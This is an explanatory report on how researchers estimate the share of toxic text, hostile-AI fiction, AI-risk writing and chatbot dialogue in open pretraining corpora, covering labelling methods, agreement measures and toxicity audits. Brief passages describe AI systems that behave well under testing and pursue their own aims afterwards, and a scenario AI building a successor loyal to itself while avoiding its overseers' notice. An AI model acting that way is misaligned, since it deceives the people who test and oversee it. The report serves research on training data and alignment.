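# Estimating how much alignment-relevant text open pretraining corpora contain

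## What open pretraining corpora are and why people count AI-related text in them

A pretraining corpus is the text on which developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Most companies keep their corpora private, but several research groups have published theirs for anyone to download. These open corpora range from about 156 billion to 240 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from web pages, so it includes insults, pornography, stories about hostile robots, essays on the dangers of AI, and transcripts of people talking to chatbots. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, suspect that such text affects how a model later behaves. They call for audits of the open corpora to find out how much of this alignment-relevant text they contain.

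### Pretraining, base models and post-training

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. This repeats across the corpus, typically in one pass or a few, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. A user can get a translation, for example, by typing an English sentence followed by "translated to French is", because the most likely continuation is the French version.

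A base model is of little use to most people. Baack notes in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) that it does not reliably follow instructions and is apt to reproduce biased or unverified content from its training data. Developers therefore post-train it, which means training it further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers people prefer. This stage uses far less text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens before post-training. They then post-trained it on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens over two passes, less than 1% of what the model had already processed.

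Corpora are divided into documents. For web text, a document is the text from a single URL. Elsewhere it may be a court opinion, a file of code or a whole book, so sizes vary widely. In The Pile, a well-known corpus, the average Wikipedia document is about 1 kibibyte, while the average document in the largest book collection is about 538 kibibytes. A category that makes up 1% of the documents can therefore make up much more or much less than 1% of the tokens, so a share means little unless its author states the unit.

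### Common Crawl and the corpora built from it

Nearly all the open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers and smaller businesses the kind of web data that only large companies like Google then had. Its crawler has saved web pages to an open archive since 2008. Common Crawl releases each crawl as a dated snapshot, and it published one of roughly 2 billion pages for every month from January to September 2026. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. About 0.7 billion of the URLs had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

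Common Crawl covers a "very, very small" share of the web, its main engineer told Baack, although people often describe it as the whole web. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, English dominates, and a growing number of sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block it. Staff also deliberately leave in hate speech because some of the archive's users study it. A percentage measured in Common Crawl is therefore only a rough guide to what people write online.

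Model developers strip menus, duplicates and unwanted material out of the raw archive before training on it, or use a version that somebody else has cleaned. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used such a version. Filtered Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.

Six corpora, or families of corpora, carry most of the audit work:

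- C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", came from researchers at Google, who filtered the April 2019 snapshot. The English version that Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.
- The Pile is a collection by the research group EleutherAI, released at the end of 2020. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers, patents, subtitles and chat logs.
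- RedPajama is the name of two corpora from the company Together AI and academic partners, which Weber, Fu and colleagues describe in *RedPajama* (2024). The first, of 1.2 trillion tokens, imitates the training data of Meta's LLaMA model. The second consists of over 100 trillion tokens of mostly unfiltered web text in five languages, from 84 snapshots between 2014 and 2023.
- Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, combined web pages with code, Reddit posts, papers, books and encyclopaedias, though Common Crawl still supplies 81% of the tokens.
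- FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, had 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots at its launch. It has grown since: *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives more than 18.5 trillion.
- DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, is a benchmark for choosing training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, released with it a pool of 240 trillion tokens and 200 billion documents from all of Common Crawl before 2023, and a filtered set of 3.8 trillion tokens.

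Most of what people have written about chatbots is missing from C4, The Pile, the DCLM pool and Dolma, which limits any count of AI-related text in them. C4 and The Pile predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022. The DCLM pool ends at about the time of that launch, and Dolma's web pages end in early 2023.

Published token counts for the same corpus differ. For C4, Dodge and colleagues report 156 billion tokens, Li and colleagues 160 billion, and both Soldaini and colleagues and Weber and colleagues 175 billion. This is partly because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cut it differently. The published figures for The Pile are further apart, at 300 billion and 387 billion. Gao and colleagues report about 0.293 tokens per byte, which implies roughly 260 billion tokens for the stored text and 395 billion for the training version, which repeats favoured components such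 as Wikipedia up to three times, so the larger published figure probably includes the repeats. Other groups list RedPajama's web corpus at 30 trillion tokens, less than a third of its raw size. Converting a percentage of a corpus into a number of tokens therefore requires knowing which version and tokenizer the percentage is based on.

### Why audits stop at the open corpora

An auditor needs the pretraining texts, but for the best-known models nobody outside the developer has them. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. Developers of many models with freely downloadable parameters also disclose little. Li and colleagues found only coarse descriptions of the pretraining data for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and Penedo and colleagues remark that developers often treat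 their data selection methods as trade secrets.

Even a fairly detailed description of a corpus is no substitute for the data. When Weber and colleagues tried to rebuild LLaMA's corpus, they found that Meta's paper specified neither the snapshots nor the details of the quality classifier, so they had to make their own choices. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on their version scored 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size on a standard set of tests. They attribute the gap partly to the low numerical precision their hardware required and partly to details of the corpus that they could not recover.

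An audit of an open corpus is at best indirect evidence about a commercial model. It is still of some use, because open and closed corpora often share Common Crawl as a source. The evidence is weakest for text that closed corpora probably contain and open ones lack. For anyone interested in fiction about AI, the obvious example is books. LLaMA's data included Books3, a large set of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Weber and colleagues withdrew Books3 from RedPajama over copyright, and Soldaini and colleagues kept it out of Dolma. Dolma's books are about 56,000 public-domain texts from Project Gutenberg, so a count of robot novels in it would miss most of the modern ones.

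### Why researchers count text about AI

People first audited pretraining corpora for toxic text, after models trained on web pages began to produce slurs and stereotypes. Baack cites Luccioni and Viviano's 2021 work on hate speech and pornography in Common Crawl as an example. Builders also had other reasons to inspect their corpora. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent search contributed more tokens to C4 than any other website, and that many of its patents had been machine-translated into English.

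The same team made an early attempt to connect a count with a model's behaviour. They asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, 294,000 questions, each of which had it choose between two ethnicities for a flattering or unflattering description. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This difference would be expected if the model had learned its bias from the text. But the comparison covers two words and one model, and the team did not change the corpus to see whether the bias changed too.

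The worry about AI-related text follows the same reasoning. A base model learns to continue text in the way similar text usually goes. If most text about AI systems shows them lying, grabbing power or killing people, a model may behave the same way when a developer casts it as an AI with an opening line like "You are an AI assistant". Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind who writes online as TurnTrout, gave this concern its common name, self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025). The term refers to the hypothesis that training models on text about misaligned AI makes them less aligned.

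In the essay's summary, Turner calls for experiments and, if they confirm the effect, for AI companies to act quickly on their training data. Readers objected that critics would use the argument to blame people who warn about AI. Turner then added a note that such people should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would hardly make a difference among the trillions of other tokens in a training corpus. That last claim is a guess about quantity, and the amounts matter to both sides. If warnings about AI are a negligible share of the corpus, one may doubt that they influence a model. But that small share may not be reassuring if they make up most of the corpus's text about AI.

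The hypothesis remains in dispute. Turner called it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that it is unlikely to drive much real behaviour. The group criticizes an experiment that gave a model the suspect documents during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Documents stand out far more there than in the middle of a pretraining corpus, and even simple post-training then removed most of the bad behaviour.

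### Why every figure is an estimate

Open pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to measure their AI-related text by reading. Dolma contains about 2.3 trillion words, which would take one person more than 17,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep, and the DCLM pool has nearly eighty times as many tokens. Soldaini and colleagues estimate that their software could run simple filtering rules over the 200 terabytes of raw text behind Dolma in five days on one large rented machine. But rules that match words don't take a document's meaning into account, so they will make mistakes that a reader would not.

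Auditors can read a small random sample or have a program label everything, and careful ones combine the two. Sampling alone works poorly for rare material. If one document in 10,000 were about AI takeover, a reader would expect to find only one in a random sample of 10,000, while the whole of Dolma would hold over 400,000. The program may use a keyword list, a classifier (a small model trained on labelled examples) or an LLM judge (a large language model that labels texts by written criteria).

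Four terms describe how the labels relate to the truth. In a hypothetical case, an auditor runs a labeller over 10,000 documents to find those about AI, and people then read all of them to check its labels.

| | Labeller flags the document | Labeller passes over it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not about AI | 100 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the category's true share of the corpus, here 100 documents in 10,000, or 1%. The flagged share is the share the labeller marks before any correction for its errors, here 180 in 10,000, or 1.8%. Precision is the fraction of flagged documents that belong to the category, here 80 of 180, or 44%. Recall is the fraction of the category that the labeller finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Although this labeller judges 98.8% of documents correctly, its flagged share is almost double the prevalence.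 Documents that are not about AI are so numerous that wrongly flagging about 1% of them adds 100 false positives, more than the 80 documents it flags correctly.

Published figures often give the share of a corpus that a filter flagged. Tice and colleagues wanted a training set with as little AI-related text as possible, so they ran a blocklist over their pretraining data, a 500-billion-token portion of DCLM, and it flagged 9.30%. That equals the share of the corpus about AI only if the list's false positives and false negatives cancel out, and a list broad enough to miss little usually flags more text that isn't about AI. The figure is an even poorer estimate of the prevalence of misalignment discourse, meaning text in which AI systems deceive, seek power, escape control or harm people, because the first stage of the list targeted general discussion of AI of every kind.

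## Which texts count as alignment-relevant

To get a better figure than a broad keyword list can give, an auditor first has to decide which kinds of text to count and where each kind ends. The seven categories below cover most of the kinds of alignment-relevant text that people worry about. Each resembles another kind of text that a person or program could easily mistake for it.

| Category | Definition | Example | Nearest neighbour |
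|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Text that insults, threatens or demeans people | A forum post that calls an ethnic group vermin | A reply that quotes the insult in order to rebut it |
| Fiction about hostile AI | An invented story in which an AI system deceives, seeks power, escapes control or harms people | A short story in which a ship's computer kills the crew | A review or plot summary of such a story |
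| Non-fiction on AI risk | Writing that argues or reports that AI systems may do serious harm, or disputes it | A newspaper essay on whether people could switch off a superintelligent machine | An article on people who misuse AI |
| Technical alignment research | Work that presents methods, experiments or proofs on making AI systems act as people intend | A paper that measures how often a model deceives its testers | An essay on AI risk that cites such papers |
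| Neutral AI writing | Text about AI that shows neither good nor bad conduct by an AI system and takes no side | A tutorial on training a neural network | A press release for an AI product |
| Favourable portrayals of AI | Text, invented or not, in which an AI system behaves well | A story in which an AI reports a security hole that would have let it escape | An advertisement that praises an AI product's speed |
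| Assistant dialogue | Text in which an AI system answers a user | A ChatGPT conversation that someone pasted into a blog | A scene in a novel where a character questions a computer |

Audits disagree about what counts as toxic text, so the definition is only a working one. A broad definition includes much ordinary fiction. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) notes that one definition applied to BookCorpus, a collection of novels for training language models, covered flirtation and anything sexual, threatening or insulting.

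Favourable portrayals of AI are easy to mistake for unfavourable ones. In many of the positive documents that Tice and colleagues generated for their experiments, the AI considers a harmful act and then decides against it. These documents share much of their vocabulary with stories about treacherous AI and differ only in the outcome, so a labeller that reads only the first page or matches keywords may well misclassify them.

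Text counts as assistant dialogue if a chatbot produced the answers, which excludes lines a novelist wrote for a fictional robot. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where language models' statements about themselves come from, and chose two sets of models partly because their training data differed in how much real chatbot dialogue it held. One set was trained on The Pile, which is too old to contain many chatbot transcripts, and the other on text drawn from Dolma, which contains some. The distinction between real and fictional AI dialogue may also matter inside a model. When Šekrst asked a small post-trained model to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day. When she asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries read like a machine's.

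The categories also overlap because they describe different properties of a text. "Fiction" is a kind of document, "favourable" describes how the AI is portrayed, and "assistant dialogue" depends on the speaker. A forum post that abuses people who fear AI is both toxic and about AI risk. If an auditor allows each document only one label, each category's share will depend on which label the auditor chooses when several apply.

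### Topic, portrayal, stance and form

It is easier to judge four properties separately and build the categories out of them:

- Topic is whether the text is about AI systems at all.
- Portrayal is how the AI systems in the text act.
- Stance is what the author thinks, for or against some particular thing.
- Form is the kind of document, such as a story, a paper, a news report or a chat.

Two texts can share a topic and a portrayal of AI but differ in stance. Suppose a research paper describes a model that behaves well while its developers are testing it and pursues its own aims once they stop, and a short story follows the same plot from the model's point of view. Both texts are about AI and portray it as deceptive, but the paper warns developers to prevent the deception, while the story treats it as a triumph for readers to enjoy.

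They also differ in form, but form doesn't reliably show stance, because fiction can be a warning too. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Tice and colleagues used as source material, describes an AI called Agent-4 that sets out to build a successor loyal to itself, and does so cautiously "so as not to vindicate the worriers". It reads like a story, but its authors hold much the same view as the paper's.

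Which property of a text an auditor should count depends on the claim at issue. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is mainly about how training data portrays AI, so a warning about misaligned AI counts as much as a gleeful story about it. Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis with synthetic documents ranging from research papers and news articles to lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots, in each of which an AI took either the aligned or the misaligned action. They varied the form and controlled the portrayal, but did not separately test whether an author's disapproval makes a difference. The complaint that people will use the hypothesis to blame critics of AI is about the author's stance, and only a count of stance would show how much of the material the critics wrote.

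Stance is harder to label than topic because it depends on a target, and tone is often a misleading guide to it. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a writer who calls a policy harsh but necessary, which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) compared tone and stance in tweets that annotators had labelled for both, and only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had a positive tone. Among the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive in tone while 63% opposed atheism. Likewise, a cheerful essay about AI may be mocking it, and a grim one may come from an engineer who thinks AI will turn out well if developers are careful.

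The closest to a direct test of the problem is in research on hate speech. Philosophers distinguish between using words and merely mentioning them, as someone does when repeating a slur to object to it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected hateful or false statements and replies that rebut them. On average, a reply repeated more than three consecutive words of the statement it rebutted. They asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, which had the lowest average error rate, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

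The confusion also affected moderation decisions. GPT-4 wrongly judged 15.8% of the rebuttals harmful among those where it mistook mention for use, compared with 4.5% among those it read correctly. Newer models probably do better, and a full-length paper on deceptive AI usually makes its position clearer than a two-line reply does. But an auditor would make the same mistake by counting every warning about AI as an endorsement of what it describes.

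### Four hard cases

Tice and colleagues printed three documents that their keyword list flagged in the text for midtraining, a late stage of base-model training on better material. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, also flagged all three in a separate check. They make a good test of the definitions. The table adds an invented fourth case, an admiring review of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew.

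| Document | Topic | Portrayal of AI | Stance on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on military AI ethics | AI | A robot searches for land mines | The reporter takes none | News report |
| Podcast on rival species | Conflict between intelligent species | None | None | Transcript |
| Article on misused AI | AI | A tool that helps or harms depending on who applies it and how | Favourable, with warnings | Opinion article |
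| Review of *2001* | A film | A computer kills people | None | Review |

The report covers a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, where advisers to the US Department of Defense collected views on the ethical use of AI. The only machine it describes in use is a 200-pound robot with an arm that passes a detector over the ground. Public comments included the view that AI could reduce civilian casualties. The document therefore counts as neutral AI writing, although its mentions of robots, missiles and explosives could easily mislead a labeller.

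In the podcast, a guest says that if another species were as intelligent as humans, the two would be in genocidal conflict until one lost. Tice and colleagues' caption describes this as conflict between humans and AIs, but the printed passage does not mention AI. Most of the passage advertises the host's free networking course, and it ends with a reading-comprehension question about the course's name. The guest may have been talking about AI elsewhere in the episode, so whether the text counts as alignment-relevant could depend on whether the auditor labels the episode, the document or the passage.

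One article calls AI possibly the most powerful tool humans have and mentions its use in diagnosing cancer. It also lists six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid, because badly applied AI is "dangerous snake oil". The harm it describes comes from developers who apply the technology to the wrong problem, so it should not count as misalignment discourse, even though that category includes text in which AI systems harm people. An auditor needs a rule that the system itself must do the deceiving or harming. Without this rule, every news item about faulty face recognition would count, and the category would no longer match the worry that a model will learn to scheme.

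A film review that describes a computer turning on its crew belongs in a count of misalignment discourse, because a model trained on the review is exposed to that portrayal. It does not belong in a count of fiction or of opinions about AI, since it is mainly about a film and its author may have no opinion about real AI.

Under the rule about who does the harm, none of the three flagged documents counts as misalignment discourse, but the film review does, even though it looks off-topic. Three examples are too few to show how often the keyword list was wrong.

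### How existing schemes sort such texts

Tice and colleagues checked their keyword list by sorting 529 documents into four classes: unrelated to AI, neutral, misalignment, and rare cases of naturally occurring positive text. They put 230 in the misalignment class. This count doesn't measure how common such text is, because most of the documents came from places likely to contain it, namely web pages with science-fiction terms, the AI-risk forum LessWrong and a library of alignment research.

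The four classes sort texts by portrayal, which suits an experiment on what models learn from portrayals. They ignore form and stance, so a robot thriller, a warning essay and a technical paper on deceptive models can all end up in the misalignment class. Tice and colleagues also include in that class any text where intelligent non-human beings are in conflict with humans. The podcast arguably qualifies under that wider definition. The total is then no longer a count of text about AI, though including such texts may be justified, since a model might learn something about hostile minds from a story about aliens.

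In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) present a scheme for classifying web pages in general. Their tool, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They wrote the definitions by hand, revised them after seeing how a large language model applied them to sample pages, and then trained small classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Their rules for borderline cases put a page in a literary style under the topic of its contents, so a novel excerpt about a first date is Social Life rather than Literature. Films are Entertainment, unless the page discusses them as art, which makes them Art & Design.

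WebOrganizer classifies pages by topic and format separately, and the results support this choice. Wettig and colleagues measured how well a page's topic predicts its format, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and got about 0.10. They also used a standard algorithm to group pages by similarity of content, without defining any categories. The groups matched the topics fairly well (0.46) and the formats poorly (0.13). An auditor who used automatic grouping to find text about AI would therefore probably get papers, news and stories mixed together.

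The labels are too coarse for counting AI-related text, though. None of the 24 topics is AI. Wettig and colleagues wanted a short list in which every topic held a reasonable part of the corpus, so they merged smaller subjects into larger ones, such as mathematics into Science & Technology. A paper on deceptive AI would probably be labelled Science & Technology in the Academic Writing format, alongside papers on soil chemistry. The film review would be labelled Entertainment. No format covers chatbot transcripts, so they would have to go under something like Q&A Forum or Comment Section. There is also no label for portrayal or stance. Because each page gets only its most prominent topic, a long article with one chilling paragraph about AI would be labelled by its main subject. Wettig and colleagues leave multiple labels per page to future work.

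Even a format label is a crude guide to how a text tells its story. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma on twelve features, such as how far a passage presents events through a character's eyes and how much conflict it contains. They found that pages in WebOrganizer's Creative Writing format varied among themselves as much as the whole sample did. That format could include both a first-person story told by a vengeful computer and a song lyric that mentions a robot. If point of view turns out to affect what models learn, an auditor would have to measure it directly, on a scale.

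### Whether annotators agree

A definition is of little use if two people who apply it to the same documents label them differently. The simplest check is the share of documents on which they agree, but for a rare category that share is almost always high, and it would be 100% if both annotators answered "no" to every document.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of yes and no answers:

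kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each read the same 1,000 documents and mark those that contain misalignment discourse.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Anna: no | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

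The two raters agree on 980 of 1,000 documents, or 98%. Each says yes to 2% of the documents and no to the rest. By chance, they would both say yes 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time and both say no 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, which is mediocre.

The low value reflects real disagreement. Of the 30 documents that at least one of them marked, both marked only 10. This doesn't show in their totals, since each would report a share of 2%. The share is 1% if only the documents that both marked truly belong, and 3% if all 30 do.

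Kappa also depends on how common the category is in the sample, even when the annotators are equally careful. Suppose two annotators each find 90% of the documents that belong to the category, wrongly mark 1% of the others, and make mistakes independently. If half the documents in the sample belong, the annotators agree on 90% of the sample and kappa is 0.80. If only 1% belong, they agree on 98% but kappa is 0.42. An auditor who tests a definition on a sample with a high share of relevant documents will therefore get a much higher kappa than they should expect in the corpus itself. Tice and colleagues labelled such a sample, with 43% of its 529 documents in the misalignment class, and their description of the labelling gives no agreement figure.

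Published agreement figures for comparable judgements are respectable but not high. When Johnson and colleagues had two people judge how events in a passage relate to each other, such as whether one caused the other, kappa was 0.68. F1, an average of precision and recall with one annotator's labels taken as the truth, was 0.90 on the same judgements. F1 is probably higher because some answers are so common that two people often agree by chance, which kappa corrects for. For ratings on a five-point scale, a similar chance-corrected measure averaged 0.75 for characters and 0.69 for settings. The annotators had spent several months refining the guidelines. Most of their passages came from text that a program had already scored as likely to be narrative, and random web pages would contain far fewer clear cases.

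Wettig and colleagues report much higher numbers, but for a different comparison. They had the same language model label pages twice, with the categories in a different order, and it gave the same topic 98% of the time and the same format 97% of the time. These figures exclude pages on which the model was less than 75% confident, which were 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. They also show only that the model is consistent, not that its labels match those a careful reader would choose. With 24 topics of moderate size, chance agreement is only about 5%, so correcting for chance hardly lowers the figure for topics. For a yes-or-no question about misalignment discourse, where nearly every answer is no, 98% agreement could be anywhere from excellent to no better than chance.

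## Audits of toxic text

Researchers have counted toxic text for longer than any other kind of alignment-relevant text, so these audits are the best guide to how far to trust a count. Their results vary widely. Auditors have flagged anywhere from 0.01% to 39% of C4 as toxic, depending on the version of the corpus, the tool and its settings. The audits from 2020 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because their corpora are old and most of their tools came from work on short online comments, but they still give the best evidence of why the results vary.

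### Toxic text in GPT-2's training data

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) includes one of the earliest audits of toxic text in training data. It found that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, sometimes produced insults and slurs after harmless prompts. To look for a cause, Gehman and colleagues examined GPT-2's training data and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each held about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

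*RealToxicityPrompts* scored pages from OpenWebText and OpenAI's WebText with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective gives a text a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. With a cut-off of 0.5, the paper flagged 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of OpenAI's WebText. OpenAI's figure was higher even though the company had excluded links from sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities.

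Perspective also scores texts for properties narrower than toxicity. In OpenWebText, 5.5% of pages passed the cut-off for identity attacks and 7.9% for flirtation, both well above the figure for general toxicity. OpenWebText scored worse than OpenAI's collection on those two properties and on threats, so the ranking of the two corpora depends on which property is measured.

Three of the researchers also judged 100 OpenWebText documents, and Perspective agreed with them 88% of the time. In a random sample, labelling every document harmless would match their judgements more often, about 98% of the time if the 2.1% figure is correct. The close correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores (0.83) suggests that the sample contained many toxic documents. In that case, the check shows that Perspective can distinguish clearly toxic documents from clearly harmless ones, but not how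 often it wrongly flags an ordinary document.

### The same pages, five rates

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) examines a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's November and December 2020 snapshot, which came to 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. The paper looks for hate speech using a list of hateful words and phrases; HateSonar, a fairly simple classifier trained on forum posts and tweets; and Delimit, a neural classifier trained on social media. The page counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

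| Rule for flagging a page | Flagged share | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 listed term | 17.78% | 1,038,000 |
| At least 3 listed terms | 6.38% | 372,000 |
| At least 10 listed terms | 1.16% | 68,000 |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 235,000 |
| Delimit | 5.24% | 306,000 |

A long news page with a single slur in its comment section would count as hate speech under the loosest rule but not under the two stricter ones. Of the pages that contained any listed term, 64% contained only one or two, so raising the cut-off from one term to three removes about 665,000 pages from the count.

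Luccioni and Viviano settled on three terms because they knew that word lists produce many false positives. They concluded that the three methods gave similar estimates of the proportion of hate speech, from 4% to 6%. This agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends partly on the choice of three terms, and because classifiers, like human annotators, can flag similar numbers of pages without flagging the same ones. If Delimit and HateSonar flagged no page in common, together they flagged 9.26% of the sample.

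Samples of the flagged pages suggest that the methods found different kinds of content. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, and many of the pages Delimit flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Nobody labelled a random sample by hand, so none of the five rates can be confirmed as accurate.

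The audit also tested a common way of cleaning web text, which drops pages that are hard to predict for a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia. This worked for pornography, as pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11% of the lowest-quality third of the sample and 0.42% of the highest. But Delimit flagged 5.66% of the lowest third for hate speech and 5.77% of the highest, so the method would keep hate speech that is well written.

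### Cut-offs, sentences and documents

Audits that use classifiers also depend on a cut-off. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the Perspective classifier over a version of C4 that still included the pages its makers had removed for containing rude words. A cut-off of 0.95 removed 2% of the data, 0.9 removed 5%, 0.7 removed 14%, 0.5 removed 24% and 0.3 removed 39%. Perspective's documentation recommends cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so an auditor following it could report anywhere from 5% to 39% of the same data as toxic. Longpre and colleagues state that they have no ground truth, and that "toxic" in their paper means only that a document triggered the classifier.

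At a cut-off of 0.5, this is more than ten times the share that Gehman and colleagues flagged in OpenWebText with the same tool. The corpora differ, but probably not by that much. Web pages are far longer than the comments Perspective was trained on, and a page's score may depend on whether the auditor submits it whole or splits it and keeps the highest score. Perspective also changes over time, so a figure from 2020 may not be comparable with a later one. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) measures how these changes affect toxicity results.

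The broadest of the early audits, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), covered ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. Depending on the corpus, a classifier flagged 1% to 16.5% of documents, and a list of toxic words flagged 0.01% to 16.6%. In C4, the classifier flagged 5.75% and the word list 0.01%, probably because C4's makers had already removed pages with such words. The classifier flagged the largest share in OpenWebText, nearly eight times what Gehman and colleagues had found in the same corpus.

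A likely reason is that *What's In My Big Data?* counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence in it, so small error rates on sentences add up quickly. The median OpenWebText document has 634 tokens, or roughly 30 sentences. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 200 and its errors were independent, it would flag 14% of harmless documents of that length (1 − 0.995^30). The chance rises with length, so a novel would almost certainly count as toxic.

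Toxic documents tend to be long, so they make up a larger share of a corpus's text than of its documents. Longpre and colleagues found that the documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average document. If 5% of the documents were toxic and had that length, they would hold 12.5% of the text. Books were the most toxic part of The Pile, although the quality classifier rated them highly. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective flagged 9.1% of 100,000 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Much of the flagged text is presumably rude dialogue between characters.

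### A language model as the judge

More recent work uses language models to judge whole pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Omni label 1 million web pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Their prompt separates toxic pages, which promote something harmful, from "topical" ones, which only discuss it. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while an encyclopaedia article on the history of riots is topical.

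| Corpus | Toxic | Of which sexual | Of which self-inflicted harm | Topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

All figures are shares of documents. FineWeb's toxic share is almost as high as raw Common Crawl's, but its toxic pages contain less pornography and more self-inflicted harm, a category that includes extreme dieting. Health misinformation and instructions for fraud also count as toxic here, though Perspective was not designed to detect them. In FineWeb and C4, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one, so an audit that counts topical pages as toxic could quadruple the rate.

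This audit was checked better than the earlier ones. Two experienced annotators labelled 491 pages, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. On these pages, the prompt found 79% of the toxic pages with a precision of 0.87. Perspective, run on 500-character pieces of each page with the highest score kept, had a precision of 0.80 but found only 51%. The choice of model matters as much as the prompt. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, its smaller Gemma 2 found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni, which may explain part of the gap.

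The test pages are not typical of the web, however. Up to a third of them were toxic, and many of the rest were difficult topical pages. Judging by its precision and recall, the prompt wrongly flagged up to about 6% of the non-toxic test pages. The rate must be lower on ordinary pages, since the prompt flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl. But even a 1% rate would mean that about a quarter of the flagged Common Crawl pages were false positives.

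### Errors on dialect and on text about minorities

GPT-4 Omni did worst on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. Toxicity detectors that rely on words common in abuse make a related mistake. Gehman and colleagues cite studies in which detectors overestimated the toxicity of texts that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man." Presumably "gay" appeared in so many insulting training comments that the detectors treated it as an insult.

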